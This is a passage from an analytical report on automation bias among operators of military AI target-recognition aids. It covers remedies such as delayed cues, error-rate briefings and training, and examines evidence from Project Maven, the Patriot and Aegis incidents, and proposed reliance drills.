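These alerts relied on the computer having data about the event. Aided target recognition has no such data on an uncued target such as the truck, or the software would have boxed it. An eye tracker could instead mark ground the operator has not yet looked at. It would sometimes send her back needlessly, because people can notice things without looking straight at them, as the soldiers did with 72% of the civilians they never glanced at. It would also miss some failures, because people can look at a target without recognising it, as happened with the faint T's. It also needs careful calibration, which failed for two of Jei and colleagues'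 participants in the session with alerts.

### Searching before the cues appear

The operator could also search each image unaided, then see the aid's boxes and look again. During the first search, she cannot use the boxes to decide which areas to skip, and she forms her own opinion of an object such as a hay bale before a box suggests that it is a truck.

In the invented example from the section on tunneling, showing the cue boxes from the start raises detection of marked targets from 70% to 95% but lowers detection of unmarked targets from 70% to 50%. If operators search before the boxes appear, they should still find 70% of the unmarked targets, and the boxes should then raise detection of marked targets to 95%.

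| Share of targets marked | No software | Cues from the start | Search first, then cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 70% | 59% | 75% |
| 60% | 70% | 77% | 85% |
| 80% | 70% | 86% | 90% |

In every row, searching before the boxes appear is better than having them from the start, and the advantage is largest when the software marks few of the targets. But the operator may take the first search less seriously once she learns that boxes will follow. If she finds only half of the unmarked targets in that search, the advantage disappears.

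This method is slower because the software no longer shortens the search. With 32 objects in the scene, inspecting an image with no target takes about nine seconds before any box appears, and the operator then has to check the boxes. That is too slow for someone with 17 seconds to stop a drone. The method would suit someone reviewing recorded images, or a unit that applies it to a sample of images to see what its operators and its software each miss.

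Searching first can also make people too slow to accept a correct box. In a study by Dzindolet and colleagues, students answered before the detector did, and most still preferred their own answers after learning that the detector had done far better. Baker and colleagues' experiment on delayed cues does not settle how much searching before the cue appears helps people resist false cues.

### Telling people the error rate

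The simplest remedy for poorly calibrated trust is to tell users how reliable the aid is. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) tested this in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* with 70 students who looked for mines in sonar images of the seabed. Software drew a rectangle around anything it classified as a mine. Half of the images contained a mine.

The software had two settings, both correct on 83 of 100 images. The low setting gave false alarms on 12% of the images without a mine and missed 11 of the 50 mines. The high setting gave false alarms on 24% and missed five. Every student used both settings, but only half were told which one was on and what its false alarm rate was.

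Students who knew the rate trusted the software more. They also kept about the same criterion on both settings, while uninformed students became more ready to report a mine when the software gave more alarms. Keeping the criterion steady was the better response because mines were equally common throughout. But knowing the rate did not significantly improve students' ability to tell mines from other objects.

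Trust also did not differ between the two settings, even among students who knew about them. Students had little reason to trust one setting much more than the other, because overall accuracy was the same and the share of rectangles that marked real mines fell only from 87% to 79%.

The wording of the briefing may have limited its value. According to the published script, students heard that the software would give a false alarm on 24% or 12% "of the trials". Those rates applied only to images without a mine. The rates across all images were 12% and 6%. A student who took the script literally would have expected twice as many false alarms as she got. Knocton and colleagues suggest that future studies give people the predictive value instead.

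The software helped surprisingly little. Students were right on 70% of images in their first unaided block and 84% in a later unaided block, compared with 81% and 82% with the software. If their errors were independent of the software's, perfectly combining their judgments with its output would have given about 92% accuracy. Students using the software fell about 10 points short of that, whether or not they knew its error rate.

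### Being told or finding out

An operator can also learn how good the software is by using it. Her experience comes from the ground she works on, but it builds up slowly, and only if she learns which boxes marked real targets. After 20 boxes from software with a predictive value of 80%, her estimate could easily be off by as much as 18 percentage points. After 100 boxes, the margin is about eight points. A stated figure is precise from the first box, but it may have been measured in a different place.

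How an observer combines the reliability figure she is given with her own experience depends on how much weight she gives the figure. Suppose she is told that 80% of the aid's boxes are right, but only half are right in the forest where she is working. If she gives the figure the same weight as 20 boxes of experience, her estimate will fall to 65% after 20 boxes in the forest. If she gives it the weight of 200, her estimate will still be 77%. A briefing should therefore say where the figure comes from and how many images it is based on, so that she knows how quickly to abandon it.

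A single average reliability figure can also hide large differences between conditions. In a submarine periscope simulation, *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* (2023) gave 98 students an aid for identifying ships and their headings. The aid was always right in clear weather, right half the time in haze and never right in fog. Its overall accuracy of 50% would lead a user to doubt it in all weather. A separate figure for each kind of weather, or just advice to ignore the aid in fog, would help the user far more. According to the title, meaningful communication helped people calibrate their trust, but superficial human-like features did not.

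### Practising on the machine's mistakes

Training can reduce automation bias by exposing people to errors before the errors matter, on the theory that someone who has caught the software being wrong will keep checking it. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, tested this with 24 people who ran a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults. People who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked more of the evidence behind the aid's later advice, though still not all of it. Those who later followed a wrong diagnosis tended to be the ones who checked least.

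A more accurate aid is harder to train with because it makes few mistakes to practise on. A trainer could make half of the aid's boxes false, but operators would then learn to expect that rate, which would make them less accurate with the real software. Training that improves checking may therefore worsen calibration. A sensible order would be for trainees to practise on many errors first, then learn the real error rate, and finish with a long run at that rate.

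Trainers also have to choose which errors to show. Absurd errors, such as a target box on an empty road, are the most memorable, but they lower trust more than other errors do and teach the least, because trainees would have caught them anyway. Plausible errors, such as marking hay bales that look like trucks, are better practice.

Feedback on how often the operator and the software are each right should help her judge the software's accuracy better than she could from how often it agrees with her. But people in the dot experiments got feedback after every trial and still did worse than the aid alone, and the 2025 study of feedback designed for calibration found no gain in accuracy.

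Practice at finding mines helped most in Knocton and colleagues' study, and was associated with a 14-point rise in unaided accuracy. Such practice may be the best use of training time for new operators, since someone who can recognize a mine or a truck can use the same skill to reject false cues, accept true ones and find uncued targets. Experienced operators have less to gain from it.

### When one remedy undoes another

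Many of these remedies compete for the operator's time. Suppose she has 20 seconds for an image with 50 objects, and the software has boxed five. If she spends one second on each box, she has time to inspect all 45 other objects at 0.29 seconds each. If training teaches her to check boxes carefully and she spends three seconds on each, she has five seconds left, enough to inspect only 17 of the other 45. She accepts fewer false cues, but has less than a 40% chance of inspecting an uncued target.

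A stricter threshold would leave her fewer boxes to check. With two boxes at three seconds each, she has just enough time left to inspect the other 48 objects. But the software would leave more targets unmarked, and these tend to be the ones she also finds hardest to see.

Having the observer search the whole image increases false reports, because each extra object is another chance to mistake a bale for a truck. If she wrongly reports 2% of the non-targets she inspects, going from 17 unboxed objects to 45 raises the expected number of false reports from about 0.3 to 0.9 per image.

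## From experiments to soldiers and imagery analysts

Most people in these experiments were students or online volunteers, who worked for a session or two with an aid whose errors the experimenters had chosen. A soldier or an imagery analyst may use one system for years, over ground that is mostly empty, and seldom learns which of the system's boxes were right. The table shows the direction in which each difference probably shifts people's behavior.

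| In the field | Missed uncued targets | Accepted false cues | Trust | Tests so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More skilled operators | Unclear | Fewer | Better calibrated | Cadets against civilians, on wrong advice |
| Less time per image | More | More | Little change | Indirect |
| Rarer targets | More | Smaller share, larger number | Lower | Mixed with other changes |
| Costlier errors | Fewer, if people fear misses | Fewer, if people fear false reports | Little change | Small rewards and cover stories |
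| Little feedback | More, if the software is good | More, if the software is good | Drifts from the truth | Some, with mixed results |
| Long use of one system | More | More | Slower to change | Up to a few hundred trials |
| Errors that cluster | More in bad conditions | More in bad conditions | Too high after a change | Shifting reliability, and one real radar algorithm |

The effect of skill has been tested most directly. In the aircraft survey, West Point cadets gave up a right answer on wrong advice in roughly 11% of cases, and the public did so in 35%. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training and exposure to AI made the difference, though they say they can't prove it. The cadets were also better at telling the aircraft apart, which alone would produce a gap. If both groups believed the advice was right 80% of the time, then by the formula for sensible deference the public,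 who were barely better than chance in practice, should always have taken it. The cadets, who were right 77% of the time, should have given up a right answer for wrong advice in about 45% of cases.

The public also took the survey in 2023 or earlier and the cadets in May 2025, so they may have differed in their experience of AI. Only 236 of the 529 cadets invited completed it, for a little course credit. Cadets also don't work as imagery analysts. Even the volunteers in See, Davis and Kuperman's test on real radar images had never used radar operationally. The nuclear device experiment included eight soldiers and eight civilians, too few to show whether one group was more prone to attentional tunneling.

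Time pressure probably leads people to search less of the unmarked ground and check fewer boxes, whatever they think of the machine. Gardony and colleagues' two checkpoint experiments come closest to testing this, because soldiers decided much faster in the second, but the displays also changed. Experiments by Nicoll and by Monfort and colleagues varied how rare targets were, but always changed something else at the same time. Higher stakes could lead people to check more or less. Wiczorek and Meyer's students checked more when they thought they were screening for cancer, while Bartlett and McCarley's participants behaved much the same with or without points at stake.

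Lack of feedback and long use may matter most because they act together. Suppose a sceptical operator with a d′ of 1.5 starts out believing that only half of the software's boxes are right. She checks every box, using the best criterion for that belief. Nobody tells her which boxes were right, so after each batch she uses the share she accepted as her new estimate of the software's predictive value.

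| Actual predictive value | Belief at the start | After 1 batch | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 66% | 79% | 87% | 92% |
| 30% | 50% | 39% | 31% | 24% | 19% |

In both cases, her belief about the detector overshoots the true value and keeps moving away from it. With the better detector, she accepts 23% of the false cues in the first batch and 69% in the fourth, although she has checked every one. With the worse detector, she moves toward rejecting every cue. Real operators get some feedback, as when a patrol reaches the vehicle, and that would slow the drift. The upward drift isn't certain, because when Rittenberg and colleagues gave no feedback, trust fell even in the group whose aid improved from 50%.

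### Detectors outside their training conditions

Laboratory aids usually err at random, so participants see an error every few trials. Real detectors can work well for weeks and then fail repeatedly when conditions change.

*This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports such a failure, which Major General Daniel Simpson, a US Air Force intelligence official, described in 2021. An experimental program did well at first, when it had to find one surface-to-surface missile viewed at a slant. It then had to find several missiles in data from another sensor, which viewed them from almost overhead. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but rated its own accuracy at 90%. He blamed the training data.

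This account comes from one official's remarks. The article doesn't give the number of images or specify whether the 25% is a hit rate or a predictive value. If it is a predictive value, 75 of every 100 boxes were false. An operator with a d′ of 1.5 who trusted the program's stated confidence would accept 57 of those false boxes, compared with five if she knew the true predictive value. Displaying the detector's confidence would therefore do the most harm when she most needed a warning.

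The figures most often compared with human performance come from Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that began in 2017 by using AI to find objects in drone video. York (2024), in the Kyiv Independent's *Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields*, repeats Bloomberg's report that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time and Maven about 60%, or 30% in snow. The article doesn't give the number of images, the false alarm rate or the test date, so the figures are hard to interpret.

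If these figures are hit rates, the benefit of Maven depended on how the soldiers searched. In good conditions, a soldier who searched everything and also used the boxes would find 94% of the tanks, assuming the soldier's errors were independent of the software's. A soldier who looked only at the boxes would find 60%, or 30% in snow. At the rates Moher and colleagues measured with accurate circles, marks help overall only if they cover more than about 45% of targets, so they would help at 60% coverage but not at 30%. Performance would probably be worst just after the first snowfall, before soldiers learned that the software was poor in snow and went back to searching for themselves.

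Such figures also go out of date quickly. In Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a book on Project Maven, says that in February 2022 the algorithms were not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks. The Americans gathered more satellite images and had the algorithms retrained overnight. Retraining them was good engineering, but an analyst could come back to a different detector behind the same display, and her experience of the old one could mislead her. Manson also says that automatic target recognition has not succeeded on autonomous drones. Algorithms adapted from satellite images to drones could recognise a Chinese destroyer only sometimes.

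Accounts of Maven's first deployments seem to conflict. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats a Defense One report that the algorithm identified people, vehicles and buildings with about 80% accuracy a week into combat trials. Kraus (2026) writes in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, that more than half of the early detections were wrong. The two accounts may describe different places and weeks, but both could also be true of one detector. The detector in the 1,000-tile example is 95% correct, yet an operator would notice that only 27% of its boxes mark trucks.

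All these numbers date from 2024 or earlier, and none of them describes a detector in use today.

### What operators do with the boxes now

*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a 2026 explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the current display. Computer-vision models find potential targets in live satellite or drone video, and each appears in a yellow box. Analysts review and validate the labels. A user can then select a detection, compare the available weapons and order the strike without leaving the program.

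CSIS says this speeds up decisions without any loss of rigour, but its evidence concerns only speed and staffing. The 20-person cell matched a cell of more than 2,000 in exercises in 2023 and 2024. These were part of Scarlet Dragon, a series in which the 18th Airborne Corps tried out Maven with its own soldiers (Probasco, 2024, *Building the Tech Coalition*). In the first exercise, in late 2020, an algorithm searched commercial satellite images for an inflatable tank standing in the open, according to C4ISRNET. Finding that tank is little evidence that the algorithm could find a truck under trees.

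The best-known description of an operator at work comes from Manson. GZERO Media (2026) reports her account of an Army artillery targeter who was sceptical at first but later found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little idea why the machine had flagged each target. Kraus quotes an officer using the same words. The officer and the targeter are probably the same man, in which case the claim rests on one unnamed soldier speaking to one reporter.

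His clicking doesn't prove automation bias, because whether it was reasonable depends on how many of the boxes were right, and nobody has published that figure. An operator with a d′ of 1.5 would make the fewest errors by accepting 99 in every 100 boxes if 95% were right, but the same clicking would be reckless if only 70% were. Kraus says special operators in Somalia had the opposite reaction, finding Maven's first software useless and disconnecting it. The sceptic in the earlier calculation could do either without being careless, depending on which detector she had.

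The pace of work makes checking harder. GZERO Media reports that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards. If a cell of 20 people in two shifts handled all of them, each target would get about 14 minutes of one person's time at the lower rate and under three at the higher. In practice many cells share the work, so the comparison only shows how the time per target shrinks. According to Manson in Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, says that AI has cut some processes from days or hours to seconds.

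A cue can correctly detect an object but wrongly indicate a target. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that the military's human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack, according to *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026). The attack killed two men and took the right arm of a third, who said that they were farm labourers on their way home. Maven detected the vehicle correctly, but if the man's account is true, the detection was a false cue to a target, and people mistook the vehicle for one. The US military rejected his claim and has not released the results of a second review, so anyone counting Maven's errors would have had no official reason to include this case.

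People can also fail to consult the software. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that analysts had overlooked new walls and a separate entrance in satellite images of a compound that contained a school. Reviewers who noticed an anomaly would commonly ask for computer vision to compare the images, but it is unclear whether anyone did. An aid that people use only when they are already suspicious can't show them what they have overlooked. The article's sources are former officials and unnamed people familiar with parts of the campaign.

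Official material from 2025 adds little about accuracy. The manager of the Army's small-drone programme told Lafontaine that aided target recognition had not yet been fielded, so the squad leader's praise is the only feedback from that group of users. An April 2025 Government Accountability Office audit of the Pentagon's wider effort to connect sensors with commanders, cited by CSIS, found "limited awareness of experimentation lessons learned", so one unit may not hear what another has discovered about its software.

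The accounts of Maven are also not all independent of one another. Kraus reviews Manson's book, CSIS draws on it, and GZERO Media, Bateman and Hendrix interviewed her. She works for Bloomberg, which first published the tank figures.

### Patriot and Aegis

Armies and navies have much longer experience with automated air defence. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, the 2024 study by Kahn and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares the US Army's Patriot missile system with the Navy's Aegis. Both follow aircraft and missiles by radar, so instead of a picture of the object, the operator sees a track with an identity such as "friend" or "hostile", which works much like a cue.

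The two systems offer similar levels of automation. The operator can identify each track herself, the system can identify it and leave her to fire, or the system can fire unless she stops it. The services differed in how they told people to use them.

The Patriot missile system had done well in the 1991 Gulf War, and Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement its default. Critics said that training relied on "rote drills" and gave little practice in judgement. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot was involved in three friendly fire incidents. In two of them, it misclassified coalition aircraft, and three people died. In some of the incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode, so a person confirmed the engagement of a wrongly identified track. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, found a chain of human and machine failures, including displays and software badly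 suited to the mission.

The Navy assigns several qualified sailors to identify a track, even when Aegis could do it alone, and a 1991 training manual warns that the equipment for recognising friendly forces may be faulty. Yet in 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly shown a climbing civilian aircraft. The crew, who were fighting Iranian ships and had been warned of an attack, reported a descending military aircraft.

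Kahn and colleagues conclude that doctrine and training can build in a bias towards the machine or towards the human. The Patriot guidance came before the accidents and fits them well. The Navy evidence is weaker, because the training manual dates from three years after the shootdown and may partly be a response to it. According to the 2024 study, the crew also did not seem to recognise what Aegis was showing, but Kahn and colleagues write in the 2026 paper on cadets that the crew rejected it. The difference matters because misreading calls for a clearer display, while distrust calls for information about how reliable the display is. A few accidents also can't show which approach is safer, because nobody counts the tracks that each service identified correctly, so there are no error rates to compare, and the services had different missions and enemies.

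The Patriot and *Vincennes* cases count against a simple rule that stress makes people follow the machine. Patriot operators with little time accepted wrong identifications, while the *Vincennes* crew, also under great stress, acted against a correct one. Both crews expected an attack, and each settled on the identification that fit that expectation.

### Planting errors in service

Units could measure much of this themselves. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes that organisations insert errors into an AI system's output and see whether operators catch them by checking other data. In its hypothetical military example, operators use an AI system's alerts to watch for hostile activity. Commanders would use the results to judge whether the risk of overreliance outweighs the time saved, and might introduce a checklist for reviewing alerts.

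A drill would need about 100 planted false cues, or five for each of 20 operators, to estimate within ten percentage points how often operators accept them. It should also include real targets with their boxes removed, because false cues alone would not measure tunneling. Planting false cues also changes the behavior the drill is meant to measure. If a unit sees 1,000 cues a month and 95% are right, adding 100 false ones lowers the predictive value to 86%. Operators who notice will check more carefully, so the drill will underestimate how often they normally accept false cues.
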